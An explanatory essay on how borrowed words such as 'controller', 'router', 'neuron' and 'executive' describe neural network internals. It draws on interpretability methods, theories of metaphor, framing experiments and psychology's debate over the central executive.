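# Metaphors for neural network internals and the question of central control

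## What is inside a neural network, and what do people call it?

A neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another through many layers of simple arithmetic. What it does depends on its weights, a large set of adjustable numbers set by an automatic training process rather than by a programmer. Interpretability is the field that tries to find out what a trained network has learned and how it reaches its outputs. Researchers keep finding parts that have no name, and they mostly borrow names from machines (circuit, gate, switch), organisations (expert, router, workspace) or bodies (neuron, head, motor layer).

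Many of the borrowed words imply that some parts of a network control others. A "router" would send work to other parts, a "command neuron" would give orders, and an "executive" would supervise. Experiments have to determine whether a network contains anything like this, and readers need a plain description of the parts before they can judge those experiments.

### The parts of a transformer

The networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are transformers, a design from 2017. A transformer first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one (a list of numbers, thousands long in a large model). The vectors pass through a stack of layers. At each token position the model keeps one running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. After the last layer, the model multiplies the running vector by a fixed table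 of weights, the unembedding matrix, to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. The scores determine how likely each token is to come next. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

Each layer adds to the stream twice. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the two steps as

$$h'_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_{\ell}(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_{\ell} = h'_{\ell} + \mathrm{MLP}_{\ell}(h'_{\ell})$$

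Here $h_{\ell-1}$ is the stream as layer $\ell$ receives it, $\mathrm{Attn}$ is the attention block and $\mathrm{MLP}$ is the feed-forward block. Since each step only adds, the stream at any depth equals the token's starting vector plus everything the blocks have written so far. (The formula leaves out normalisation, a rescaling of the vector before each block reads it.)

The attention block moves information between token positions using several attention heads that work in parallel. Each head compares the current position's "query" vector with the "key" vector at every position it can attend to, and turns the match scores into weights that sum to one. It then adds the weighted average of those positions' "value" vectors to the stream.

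The feed-forward block treats each position separately. It multiplies the stream by a matrix to produce a much longer list of numbers, passes each number through a simple nonlinear function (the original transformer replaced negative numbers with zero), and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return it to the stream's length. Each entry in the longer list is a neuron, and the entry's value on a given input is the neuron's activation. Each neuron also has a fixed write vector, which the block adds to the stream in proportion to the activation.

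Suppose, for example, that the stream holds only two numbers and the vocabulary has only two words. The first number is the score for "yes" and the second is the score for "oui". The starting vector is (1, 2). One attention head adds (0, 1), which makes (1, 3). One neuron has the write vector (4, −1) and an activation equal to the second number minus 2, or zero if that is negative. The second number is now 3, so the activation is 1 and the neuron adds (4, −1). The final vector is (5, 2), so "yes" has the higher score.

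If the head is deleted, the stream stays at (1, 2), the neuron's activation falls to zero, and "oui" wins by 2 to 1. Although the head's own addition favoured "oui", "yes" needs the head because the neuron reads what the head wrote. If the neuron is deleted instead, the stream ends at (1, 3) and "oui" wins again. Either part could therefore seem to decide the answer, and the arithmetic gives no reason to rank one above the other.

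### Four ways to test a part

Interpretability researchers test components, which are any identifiable parts of a network, such as a neuron, a head, a layer or a direction. A direction is a vector in the space of activations along which some property, such as how French a text is, appears to vary in strength. Barez and colleagues treat the idea that concepts correspond to directions as a useful approximation, well supported for some concepts and contradicted for others. Most tests of components use one or more of four procedures.

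In probing, a researcher trains a small classifier to predict a property of the input from the network's activations. If the classifier succeeds, the activations contain information about that property, but later layers may not use it.

In ablation, researchers remove or neutralise a component, for instance by setting its output to zero, and rerun the model. If the behaviour degrades, the component was necessary for it on those inputs. The component may still matter if nothing changes, because another pathway can do the same job.

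Patching replaces an activation with one recorded on a different input. On a second sentence in the toy model, the starting vector is the same but the head writes nothing, so "oui" wins. Replacing the head's output with the (0, 1) it wrote on the first sentence makes "yes" win. The pasted activation was enough to cause the difference in that setting.

Steering adds a chosen vector to the activations while the model runs. Researchers often get this vector by averaging the activations for each of two contrasting sets of prompts and subtracting one average from the other. Steering shows that pushing the activations along a direction can change behaviour, but not that the model relies on that direction when left alone. In the second toy sentence, for example, adding (3, 0) by hand makes "yes" win by 4 to 2, even though the neuron stays at zero throughout. Barez and colleagues similarly warn that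 in real models a steering vector may affect several features at once or work through a pathway that the model does not normally use.

### Words from machines

"Circuit" is the oldest and most exact of the machine metaphors in current use. A model's computation can be drawn as a graph, with components as points and the flow of information as arrows. A circuit is a subset of these points and arrows that together contribute to some behaviour. The standard example is a circuit that completes repeated patterns and needs two attention heads to do so. Given the tokens A B C A B, the first head writes information about each token into the position after it, so the position of C contains information about the first B. A later head, called the induction head, uses that information to find C and raises its score as the next token.

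The other machine words are looser, and a single paper can use several for one operation. Liu (2026), in *Leverage Is Not Reach*, studied what happens when a researcher adds a multiple of one neuron's write vector to the residual stream:

$$\mathbf{r}(t) = \mathbf{r} + t\,\mathbf{v}$$

where $\mathbf{r}$ is the stream, $\mathbf{v}$ the write vector and $t$ the size of the dose. Liu calls this a dial. The behaviours that it changes are "mode switches", the neurons are "gates" and "controllers", and one neuron in the model Qwen3-4B "routes" English output to Chinese. A dial has many settings and a switch has two, so the words seem to clash. They describe different ends of the same measurement. The dose turns the stream gradually towards the write vector, and at some point along the way the text flips, for instance from adding two numbers to multiplying them. With a larger dose still, the text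 collapses into repetition, for which the paper borrows from pharmacology and speaks of toxicity.

### Words from organisations

Some transformers replace the single feed-forward block in a layer with many alternatives. A small learned step scores the alternatives for each token, and only the top few run. Engineers call the blocks experts, the scoring step a router and the whole design a mixture of experts. DeepSeek-V3 uses this design. An expert need not correspond to a subject that a person would recognise, and the router is a multiplication followed by a ranking, although the names suggest specialists and a dispatcher. People also use "routing" in a separate sense, for the way attention copies information from one position to another.

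"Workspace" comes from a theory of the brain in which many specialised processes share one limited set of contents. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a paper on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, applies the word to a small set of internal representations that correspond to words the model is disposed to produce. The paper uses a related metaphor even in its basic description of the transformer, where it describes the residual stream as a shared memory that layers read from and write to. The stream is literally a vector, and layers write to it by adding to it.

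"Executive" implies the most control of these terms. Psychologists use it for processes that plan and supervise other processes. No standard part of a transformer has this name, so anyone who calls a part an executive is proposing a role for it and still has to explain what that role involves.

### Words from bodies

The word "neuron" is so familiar that people hardly notice it is a metaphor, but it shaped how researchers studied neural networks. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) trace the early habit of studying artificial neurons one at a time to the "Neuron Doctrine" of neuroscience, which holds that the single neuron is the structural and functional unit of the nervous system. Many artificial neurons and many attention heads respond to several unrelated things, so neither is a natural unit for taking a network apart. A layer has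 many attention heads and the block sums their outputs, so the word "head" does not imply control over anything.

A single neuron can still have a large effect on a model's output. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) describes an experiment on one neuron from a group labeled "say a capital". The researchers varied the neuron's strength in steps from 0 to 2 on prompts whose correct answer was a state capital. In most examples, they could flip the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from Austin to Texas. The group's label sounds like a command because it names an effect and is phrased as an order. The neuron's own description doesn't sound like one, because it only gives the condition for activating, which is the word "is" in phrases about state capitals.

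Command neurons in the strict sense belong to an older line of work on robots and simple control tasks, in which people designed the hierarchy deliberately. *A Bioinspired Synthetic Nervous System Controller for Pick-and-Place Manipulation* (2023) presents a robot controller with a "command neuron layer" of eight small subnetworks, one for each high-level command. The command to lift an object activates two simpler movements in the layer below, approaching the object and raising the closed gripper. Each movement corresponds to a pattern of motor neuron activity. "Command" describes the layer's place in the design, but the layer does not start anything by itself, because a sensory layer activates the commands in sequence.

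*Neuronal Circuit Policies* (2018) takes the reflex wiring of a worm and trains it on tasks such as balancing a pendulum. In the paper's words, two command neurons "enforce the network's decision" on the motor neurons. In this description, the network makes the decision and the command neurons pass it on. They also act against each other, and this competition keeps the pendulum up.

A "motor layer" can also be close to literal. In *Word2vec to behavior* (2019), simulated robots have a sensor layer, a hidden layer of five neurons and a motor layer, and the number of motor neurons depends on the robot's body. The workspace paper calls the first layers of a language model "sensory", the middle layers "workspace" and the last few "motor", though the model has no body. The evidence for the "motor" label is that representations in those last layers line up with the token about to come out and that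 their accuracy in predicting it rises steeply near the end, so "layers that encode the next token" would be an equally informative description.

### Which words have a fixed meaning

A word has a fixed technical meaning if someone can use the model's code or a stated procedure to check whether it applies. "Neuron", "attention head", "layer" and "residual stream" clearly meet this standard, as do "expert" and "router" within a mixture of experts.

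"Circuit" has an exact definition, but a researcher must still choose how much of the behaviour the subgraph has to reproduce. Barez and colleagues put the typical figure at 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in behaviour, and add that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once. "Workspace" does not yet have a settled definition. The workspace paper ties it to five properties that experiments can test: the contents can be verbally reported, deliberately modulated, used in internal reasoning and flexibly reused, and they make up only a small part of the model's processing. The paper does not claim other parts of the brain theory, such as recurrent loops and clearly separate input processors. The five properties are one paper's criteria, and another author could use the word without them.

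"Switch", "dial", "controller", "executive", "command" and "motor" have no standard definition across papers on transformers. "Gate" has a standard technical meaning but is also used more loosely. The feed-forward blocks in Llama 3 models contain gates in the technical sense, which are lists of numbers that multiply other numbers entry by entry. Liu uses "gate" for a particular neuron in Llama-3.1-8B whose write vector turns addition into multiplication. A reader who knows the technical meaning could easily mistake Liu's use for a fact about the architecture.

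Making Science Public's *Sandboxes and moats* (2026), a blog post on the language of AI, argues that AI metaphors differ from those of genetics because there is nothing more literal behind them yet. "Three-letter word" for a codon refers to three actual nucleotides, but the post's author found nothing comparable behind "sandbox" and "moat", its main examples. This claim is too strong for the insides of networks. Liu's "dial" describes an equation with three symbols. Researchers often lack a full account of what the later layers do with the added vector, and use "gate" or "controller" in place of one.

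### What "mechanistic" means

The field's own name has the same problem. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, found four uses of "mechanistic interpretability":

- The narrow technical use means research that discovers causal mechanisms inside a network, linking input to output through intermediate representations.
- The broad technical use takes in any study of a model's internals, causal or not.
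- The narrow cultural use refers to work by a particular community, which grew up largely around AI safety and online forums.
- The broad cultural use covers the whole of interpretability research.

Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" around 2020 to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency methods, which highlight the pixels that matter most to an image classifier. Researchers later defined the work by comparing it to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. As more people joined the field, they applied the causal requirement less strictly. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite a popular guide that called patching mechanistic but didn't apply that label to the model-editing paper it credited with the technique. Some researchers have instead asked for a complete causal path from input to output, which would exclude the induction head by itself.

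The two surveys already mentioned use slightly different technical senses. Sharkey and colleagues mean work on the mechanisms that let a network generalise. Barez and colleagues define the field as the examination of internal computations, but exclude probing on its own because it does not show how the model uses the information. This makes their sense close to the narrow one in practice, although their definition sounds like the broad one.

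A claim that one part of a network determines what others do is a causal claim, so only the narrow technical use helps with statements about control. Even a causal result can be much smaller than the words used to describe it. Liu's finding about the neuron in Qwen3-4B is that adding a particular vector changes the language of the text, but someone using the vocabulary of command would say "this neuron controls the output language."

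## How does a metaphor add untested claims?

A reader who knows what controllers do in companies or heating systems may conclude from the sentence "this neuron controls the output language" that the neuron monitors the language of the text, corrects it when it drifts, and is the only part that could do so. Liu's experiment tested none of these claims, and the writer may not have meant them.

The source of a metaphor is the familiar thing it borrows from, such as a company, and the target is what it describes, such as part of a network. An implication is a statement that is true of the source and that readers may come to believe about the target. The most important implications here are control claims, which are claims that one component determines what other components or the whole model do.

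### What carries over from source to target

The philosopher Max Black gave an early account of the transfer in *Metaphor* (1955). To understand his example, "man is a wolf", a reader needs only to know what people commonly believe about wolves, for instance that they are fierce, hungry and always hunting, and doesn't need any zoology. Black called this stock of beliefs the "system of associated commonplaces". The reader looks for facts about people that fit it, and so notices human rivalry more than human kindness. Black described this as an interaction because the human subject also limits which beliefs about wolves can apply, and the metaphor makes wolves seem a little more human.

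The commonplaces a metaphor brings to mind need not be true. Someone who reads that a component is an "executive" will apply the popular picture of an executive, who knows what is going on and whose instructions people follow. Real executives often learn late what their branches are doing and struggle to change it. The reader may therefore credit the component with more control than real executives have.

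Black's account does not separate the implications that somebody has checked from those that nobody has. Mary Hesse, a philosopher of science, made that separation in *Models and Analogies in Science* (1963). She compared a gas to a collection of billiard balls and sorted the properties of the balls into three classes:

- The positive analogy contains the properties that scientists know the source and target share. Molecules move and collide, as balls do.
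- The negative analogy contains the properties that they know the target lacks. Balls have colours and molecules do not.
- The neutral analogy contains the properties that they have not yet placed in either class.

Research moves properties out of the neutral class and into the positive or negative analogy. Billiard balls take up room, for example, while the simplest theory of gases treats molecules as points. In 1873 Johannes van der Waals described real gases better by giving the molecules a volume, so taking up room joined the positive analogy. Balls also lose a little energy in each collision and eventually stop. The molecules of a gas in an insulated box keep moving, so this loss of energy joined the negative analogy. Hesse valued the neutral class because it gives scientists predictions to test. It also contains the metaphor's untested claims, since a reader can't tell from the word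 "ball" which properties the physicist has checked.

Hesse's classes help a reader to sort implications, but they do not predict which ones will come to mind. The psychologist Dedre Gentner (1983), in *Structure-Mapping*, proposed rules for this. She represents knowledge as statements about objects. An attribute concerns one object, as in YELLOW(sun), and a relation connects two or more, as in ATTRACTS(sun, planet). A higher-order relation connects whole statements, as in "the sun's attraction causes the planet to revolve". To interpret an analogy, a reader pairs each source object $b_i$ with a target object $t_i$ and follows three rules:

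$$A(b_i) \not\to A(t_i)$$

$$R(b_i, b_j) \to R(t_i, t_j)$$

$$R'\big(R_1(b_i,b_j),\,R_2(b_j,b_k)\big) \to R'\big(R_1(t_i,t_j),\,R_2(t_j,t_k)\big)$$

The reader drops attributes, tries to keep relations, and prefers relations that a higher-order relation ties together. Gentner calls this preference the systematicity principle. In "the atom is like the solar system", the sun pairs with the nucleus and a planet with an electron. Readers conclude that the electron revolves around the nucleus, but not that the nucleus is yellow. The sun is both hotter and more massive than a planet, but only the difference in mass carries over, because mass, distance, attraction and revolution depend on one another and temperature is not part of that system.

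These rules use only the form of the knowledge, not its content, so they include no check on whether the result is true. Gentner rejected the idea that people pick out whatever is appropriate to the target, partly because analogies can also convey inappropriate material. In the encyclopedia entry *Analogy* (2025), she reports that researchers generally agree that people interpret analogies by aligning relations in this way.

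Hesse held that a property of the source need only be similar to one in the target. Gentner objected that someone would then have to explain this similarity by the similarity of its parts, and so on without end, so she required the relations to be identical. Her requirement is useful for judging the word "controls". A head office sends instructions that people understand and obey, while a neuron adds numbers to a vector. These have no relation in common until someone restates both more abstractly, for instance as "a change in A causes a change in B". That statement is true of both but much weaker than "A controls B".

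Verbs carry implications, as nouns do. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, point out that the verb in "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France" casts the program as a speaker. They add that grammar may strengthen the tendency to see an agent without being its real cause. "The neuron decides" has the same form and suggests that something is in charge, even without a noun like "executive".

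### What the word "controller" implies

Suppose a paper calls the neuron in Qwen3-4B a controller, and its readers think of a head office. They pair the head office with the neuron, the branches with the other components, and the company's results with the text. They ignore the office's address and the manager's salary because these are attributes. But they can carry over at least five claims about how the parts relate from the company to the model.

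| In a company | Implied claim about the network | What adding the neuron's write vector shows |
|---|---|---|
| Head office issues orders to the branches | The neuron determines what other components do | The added vector can change the text, but the model may not use the neuron this way when left alone |
| Head office receives reports of the results | The neuron's activation depends on the effects of its earlier activity | Nothing |
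| Head office has a goal | There is a target language, and the neuron acts to bring the text closer to it | Nothing |
| The company can replace the manager, and the branches follow the new one | Other components would respond to a different signal in the neuron's place | Later layers respond to a vector that the researcher supplied |
| The branches stop without head office | Ablating the neuron disables the rest | Nothing, because the neuron is still there |

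One part of the first row, the claim that a change at one point in the network causes a change in the output, belongs to what Hesse calls the positive analogy. The fourth row has some indirect support. The rest belongs to the neutral analogy until further experiments test it.

The systematicity principle explains why these claims arrive together. In a company they explain one another. Head office issues an order because a report showed that results were below the goal. In Gentner's notation this is a single causal statement with the report, the goal and the order inside it:

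CAUSE {AND [REPORTS(branch, office), BELOW(results, goal)], ORDERS(office, branch)}

A reader who accepts that the neuron gives orders may also assume that it has goals and receives reports, because people associate these with giving orders. Liu's other word, "dial", adds much less, since it suggests only that adjusting the neuron changes some quantity.

The absurd implications of a metaphor therefore do little harm, because no reader believes, for example, that a neuron draws a salary. The claims most likely to mislead are those that make sense for a network and fit what the experiment found.

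### The test of a meaningless name

The computer scientist Drew McDermott complained about such words in 1976, when programmers wrote AI systems by hand and named the parts themselves. He called the worst names "wishful mnemonics", and gave examples of programs and data structures with names like UNDERSTAND and GOAL. In a passage later quoted by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell and reproduced in the blog post *wishful mnemonics* (2023), he wrote that a researcher who calls the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND is "(until proven innocent) merely begging the question", and may mislead many people, "most prominently himself".

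McDermott proposed that the researcher call the loop G0034 instead and see whether anyone, including the researcher, still believes it carries out some part of understanding. The new name removes the support that the old name gave to the claim, without changing the program.

The same test works on a component, such as Liu's neuron, if we rename it from "language controller" to "N1". "Adding enough of N1's write vector changes the text from English to Chinese" is as convincing as before, because the evidence for it never depended on the name. But "N1 monitors the output language", which sounded like part of the definition of a language controller, now sounds like a hypothesis. We could test it by changing the language by some other means and checking whether N1's activation changes with it.

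Interpretability researchers usually observe something about a component before they name it, whereas McDermott's programmers could write UNDERSTAND above an empty loop before the program had done anything. The neuron group labeled "say a capital", for example, got its name from an effect on the model's output. So the test often removes less than it did in 1976, because it removes only the meaning that the name adds to the observation.

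Meaningless names also have a drawback. If a thousand components are called N1 to N1000, neither the researcher nor anyone building on the work can search for the ones that affect language. A literal description, such as "a neuron whose write vector shifts text to Chinese", states the finding without implying reports or a goal. McDermott's test works better for checking claims than for naming components.

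### Can a young theory do without metaphors?

The philosopher Richard Boyd defended some scientific metaphors in *Metaphor and Theory Change* (1979). He distinguished metaphors that help teach an existing theory from metaphors that form part of the theory itself, which he called "theory-constitutive". The comparison of the atom to a solar system is only a teaching aid, because physicists can state their theory without it. Boyd's main examples of constitutive metaphors came from cognitive psychology, which described thinking as a kind of information processing. He held that psychologists had no literal wording to replace these metaphors.

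Boyd's argument starts from how scientists refer to things. People used the word "water" to refer to a real substance long before chemists knew its composition. Boyd thought that a metaphor can likewise direct attention to a real phenomenon whose nature is still unknown. Its vagueness is useful because it leaves the details for research to fill in. A psychologist who treats memory as storage can ask how much it holds, and whether someone who forgets a name has lost it or failed to find it. This defence works only if there is a real phenomenon for the metaphor to pick out.

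Hesse had already set out a version of this dispute as a dialogue between followers of two physicists, Pierre Duhem and Norman Campbell. Duhem's follower sees a model as an aid that scientists can discard once they have the equations. Campbell's follower replies that the equations alone give no reason to extend a theory in one direction rather than another, but the untested part of an analogy does. Black had also denied that every metaphor has a literal equivalent. He thought a paraphrase could spell out the implications of a good metaphor but would lose some of its insight, partly because it would give every implication equal weight.

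Nerlich (2024), in *Hunting for AI metaphors*, applies a similar distinction to AI. She considers "neural network" one of the less dangerous terms and likens it to "code" in genetics, which helps scientists understand genetic phenomena. She thinks "reasoning" is riskier because its richer meaning leads people to attribute all sorts of things to a machine. She also warns that metaphors can give people an illusion of knowledge.

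McDermott is right about reporting results. Literal language can fully describe what happened when Liu added the vector, so nobody needs the word "controller" to report it. If a writer uses the word anyway, readers can't tell whether it is decoration or a further claim. Boyd's defense of metaphor doesn't cover this use, because it applies to metaphors for which no literal wording is available.

Boyd is right that a metaphor can help researchers choose what to study. Comparing an unexplained component with a controller suggests things to look for, such as a response to drift or a target state, but the comparison is justified only if somebody then looks for them. Boyd's defence applies better to workspace theory than to most borrowed terms, because Anthropic's researchers used the theory to derive properties that they could test. A word that stays in use for years without leading to such tests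 is a wishful mnemonic, even if it began as a reasonable guess. McDermott's phrase "until proven innocent" allows later evidence to justify a name, so his position conflicts with Boyd's less than it first appears to.

### Does wording change what readers believe?

This matters in practice only if readers draw the implications. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) tested whether they do, in an unrelated field, public opinion about crime. In *Metaphors We Think With*, they gave 485 students a short report on rising crime in an invented city. One version called crime a "wild beast preying on" the city and the other a "virus infecting" it, but the statistics were the same. The students wrote down what the city should do, and two coders who did not know which version each student had read sorted the answers into enforcement (such as more police) and social reform (such as better schools).

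Enforcement accounted for 74 per cent of the answers in the beast group and 56 per cent in the virus group. That gap is roughly 0.18 on Cohen's w, where 0.1 counts as small and 0.3 as medium. Only 15 students named the metaphor as the part of the report that had influenced them most, while the great majority chose the statistics.

In the next experiment, the reports differed by a single word, and the shares were 71 and 54 per cent among 253 online readers. The word had no effect when readers gave a synonym for "beast" or "virus" before reading a report without the metaphor. This suggests that the result depended on applying the word to crime, not on having hunting or disease in mind. In another version, 178 readers chose an issue to investigate further, and 40 per cent of the beast group chose policing or punishment, against 22 per cent of the virus group. That difference disappeared when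 the metaphor came in the last sentence. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that a metaphor shapes how people take in the information that follows it. If the same holds for research papers, a metaphor in a title will have more influence than one in the closing discussion.

In their second paper, *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (2013), participants chose from a list of policies after reading a metaphor. The paper reported an effect even among participants who could not remember which metaphor they had read.

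Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014) followed up the 2013 study in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* and found no such effect. They added a neutral version, "crime is a problem", and versions without phrases like "defense systems have weakened", which could fit either metaphor. Their four experiments, one in Dutch and three in English, had 253, 259, 252 and 1,026 readers after exclusions. Only the fourth was large enough to detect a small effect reliably. In that experiment, enforcement was the first choice of 53 per cent of the beast group, 55 per cent of the virus group and 56 per cent of the neutral group. In the experiments that also measured opinions beforehand, reading any version made people favour enforcement more.

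In *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (2015), Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied that people had come to see one of the five policies, neighbourhood watch programmes, differently. On a scale from 0 (reform) to 100 (enforcement), people had rated it at 59 in the earlier research but at 37 in 2014. They reclassified the policy as reform and combined part of Steen and colleagues' data with a new sample of their own, for a total of 876 readers. Support for enforcement was then 34.0 per cent for "beast" and 29.6 per cent for "virus". Under the old classification, the same data gave a significant effect in the opposite direction.

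The ratings give a reason for the change, but an effect that reverses when one answer moves to another category is weak evidence. A further experiment in the reply avoids this problem because its 521 readers could choose only street patrols or education reform. In the beast group, 61.0 per cent chose patrols, against 53.4 per cent in the virus group. The effect (w = 0.09) was about half the size of the one in 2011 and only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.039).

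The 2011 paper described larger differences between the metaphors than between Democrats and Republicans. In this later experiment, the gap between the parties was 22 points, nearly three times the gap between the metaphors. A single metaphor probably has little or no effect on choices from a list. Steen and colleagues did not repeat the open question from 2011, so they did not test whether people's own suggestions are easier to influence.

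Many readers are familiar with crime and already hold opinions about it, but the inside of a neural network is unfamiliar to most of them. Steen and colleagues raise the possibility that metaphors influence readers only when they need them to understand the topic. If so, readers would be more susceptible to metaphor in interpretability than in crime policy, but the experiments did not test this.

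Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether wording changes opinions about AI itself. They took published articles about language models and recommendation systems and produced two versions of each with the same substance. Where one version had "how they think and make the decisions they do", the other had "the mechanisms behind them". US readers answered questions before and after reading seven or eight pages, and 815 passed the comprehension checks. The questions covered blame for harms, loss of human control, the replacement of workers, safety testing and AI's overall effect on society.

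The researchers compared the hypotheses with Bayes factors, which measure how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another. When they pooled both technologies, the data favoured no effect of wording on 12 of the 13 outcomes and were inconclusive on the other. For language models alone, the data favoured no effect on seven outcomes, were inconclusive on five, and gave weak evidence that wording changed views on whether AI would match human teachers.

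A separate group of 97 people read articles warning of severe dangers from AI. Their view of AI's effect on society became much more negative (Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favour of a change), so a single reading session can shift at least some opinions. They also became less confident in safety testing, but that result is less certain because the questions about testing were different before and after the reading. Hou and colleagues conclude that the substance of a text may matter more than its wording, though they say small effects could build up over years of exposure.

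Hou and colleagues' results on blame are relevant to whether a system is described as an agent or as an instrument. Readers ranked the user, the developer and the AI system by responsibility for harms such as a chatbot giving a customer the wrong opening hours. In the pooled data, wording made no apparent difference to any of the three rankings. For language models alone, the evidence on the user's and the AI's share was inconclusive. By contrast, *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (Epstein, Levine and colleagues, 2020) found that describing an art-generating system as an agent or as a tool changed how people allocated credit and responsibility for the work. Its wording was directly related to the question it asked, whereas Hou and colleagues' edits were spread across articles on AI in general.

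The same difference limits what we can conclude about "controller" from Hou and colleagues' study. They varied human-like language as a whole and asked for broad opinions about AI. They did not describe one component in two ways and ask what readers believed about it. An article could leave a reader's view of AI's effect on society unchanged and still give them the false belief that a neuron monitors the output.

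None of these experiments measured how wording affects researchers. The participants were students, members of a Dutch consumer panel and people paid to take online studies. Freire and colleagues observe that experts also use intentional language about AI, but this doesn't show whether the words change what experts believe. McDermott's remark that a researcher may mislead himself is plausible and comes from inside the field, but these studies neither support nor contradict it. A direct test would be to show interpretability researchers the same result under two names, "language controller" and "N1", and ask which of the five claims about a controller they accept.

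## What did brain science learn from looking for a controller?

Psychologists and neuroscientists called parts of the brain "executives" and "command neurons" decades before anyone used such words for transformers, so they have had time to test what the words imply and to argue about whether an inner controller explains anything.

### The little man in the head

An explanation of an ability fails if it relies on an inner agent that must already have that ability. Philosophers call such an agent a homunculus, Latin for "little man". For example, saying that the eyes send a picture to the brain, where something looks at it, doesn't explain vision, because whatever looks at the picture must itself be able to see. Putting a second viewer inside the first only repeats the problem. Explanations of self-control can fail in the same way. If people keep to a task because an executive in the brain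 chooses what to attend to, we still need to know how the executive chooses.

Gilbert Ryle used a similar regress in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) against the idea that people act intelligently by first consulting a rule. A person can consult a rule intelligently or stupidly, so consulting it intelligently would require first consulting another rule, and so on, and nobody would ever act.

Ryle's student Daniel Dennett argued in *Brainstorms* (1978) that positing inner agents doesn't lead to an infinite regress as long as each is less capable than the agent it helps to explain. A theorist can divide an intelligent agent into several less capable ones, and keep dividing those until each need only answer yes or no, which a machine can do. The regress never ends if the theorist posits an executive as clever as the whole person.

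Engineers can complete this kind of breakdown for a computer chip. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, describe an early processor, the MOS 6502, level by level. Its arithmetic unit contains an adder, which consists of one-bit adders. Those consist of logic gates, and each gate consists of a few transistors, none of which can add by itself.

In *Consciousness Explained* (1991), Dennett argued against people who accept all this but still imagine a place in the brain where the results come together and become conscious. He called it the Cartesian theatre, after René Descartes, who thought that the soul met the body in the pineal gland. One of his arguments uses an illusion in which a red spot flashes and a green one follows nearby a moment later. Viewers report a single moving spot that turns green halfway across. The brain had no information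 about the second colour until the second flash, so either it delayed the experience until it had filled in the movement, or the viewers first experienced something else and then misremembered it. Dennett held that no observation could tell these accounts apart, and concluded that there is no exact moment when something becomes conscious. In his alternative, the "multiple drafts" model, many processes revise their contents in parallel and none produces a final version.

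Other philosophers dispute that argument. Even if it succeeds, it doesn't show that the brain lacks a part that coordinates the others, because it concerns the moment of becoming conscious. Dennett's earlier argument doesn't show this either, since it only requires anyone who proposes such a part to explain how it works.

### The central executive

In *Working Memory*, Baddeley (2012) describes the origin of psychology's best-known controller, the "central executive". In the early 1970s, he and Graham Hitch asked people to solve reasoning problems while remembering strings of digits. If reasoning depended entirely on the short-term store that held the digits, it should have collapsed when the store was full. With the longest strings, people took about 50 per cent longer, but their error rate stayed at around 5 per cent. In 1974, Baddeley and Hitch proposed that people have one temporary store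 for speech, another for visual and spatial information, and a central executive that directs attention.

They studied the stores first because these seemed easier. Baddeley had almost finished a book on the model, published in 1986, when he realised that it contained nothing about the executive. He filled the gap with a theory by Donald Norman and Tim Shallice, in which habits control most actions and a supervisory system overrides them when they aren't enough. Habit can handle the usual drive to work, for instance, but the supervisory system has to step in if the road is closed.

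Critics called the executive a homunculus because it did all the clever things that the stores could not. Baddeley agreed but did not think this counted against the model. He regarded the homunculus as a list of jobs that psychologists still had to explain, which they could do one at a time until the homunculus could be "pensioned off". In *Exploring the Central Executive* (1996), he started with four jobs: focusing attention, dividing it between tasks, switching between strategies, and working with long-term memory.

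The second job produced the most striking evidence for a separate ability. Logie (2016), in *Retiring the central executive*, describes an experiment that he, Baddeley and others published in 1986. They measured the longest string of digits each participant could repeat and the fastest target they could follow with a stylus, then had them do both tasks at once at those levels. Healthy adults, young and old, lost 15 to 20 per cent of their single-task performance, while people with Alzheimer's disease lost around 40 per cent. In a later experiment, the patients' extra loss stayed the same however easy or hard each task was, so difficulty alone could not explain it. The disease seemed to have damaged something that coordinates two tasks.

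Logie nevertheless doubts that there is a coordinator. He cites a 2014 brain-imaging study in which people did worse when doing two tasks at once if the tasks used overlapping brain areas, but little or no worse if the tasks used separate areas. The researchers found no area specific to doing two things together. Alzheimer's disease also damages the fibres that connect brain areas, which could explain the patients' results without any lost coordinator. This account is plausible but unproven, because a scan can miss a coordinator that is small or spread out, and another study Logie cites found extra prefrontal activity when people had to remember combinations of colour and shape.

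By 2000, Baddeley himself had also removed storage from the executive, which he assumed only directed attention. But people can repeat about 15 words that form a sentence and only about 5 unrelated words, so something must store the sounds of the words in combination with knowledge of the language. That year Baddeley added a store for such combinations, the episodic buffer, and expected the executive to do the combining.

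His group tested that expectation by having people count backwards in threes, a task that occupies the executive, while they remembered coloured shapes. Counting made their memory worse overall, but it harmed memory for combinations no more than memory for colours or shapes alone. Experiments with words in sentences had similar results. Baddeley now describes the buffer as an essentially passive store that displays combinations made elsewhere. These experiments could count against his claim about the executive because it was more specific than the claim that the executive "controls" working memory.

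Logie concludes that control may arise from many functions interacting, and that psychologists can now drop the idea of a central executive. *A Working Memory System With Distributed Executive Control* similarly replaces the executive with three interacting components.

### What counts as getting rid of a homunculus?

Stephen Monsell and Jon Driver turned this piecemeal work into a programme in 2000, in a chapter called *Banishing the control homunculus*. Verbruggen, McLaren and Chambers (2014) quote its slogan in *Banishing the Control Homunculi in Studies of Action Control and Behavior Change*: "Dissolve, deconstruct, or fractionate, the executive! Let a hundred idiots flourish!" The word "idiots" echoes Dennett, who had written about replacing clever homunculi with armies of stupid ones.

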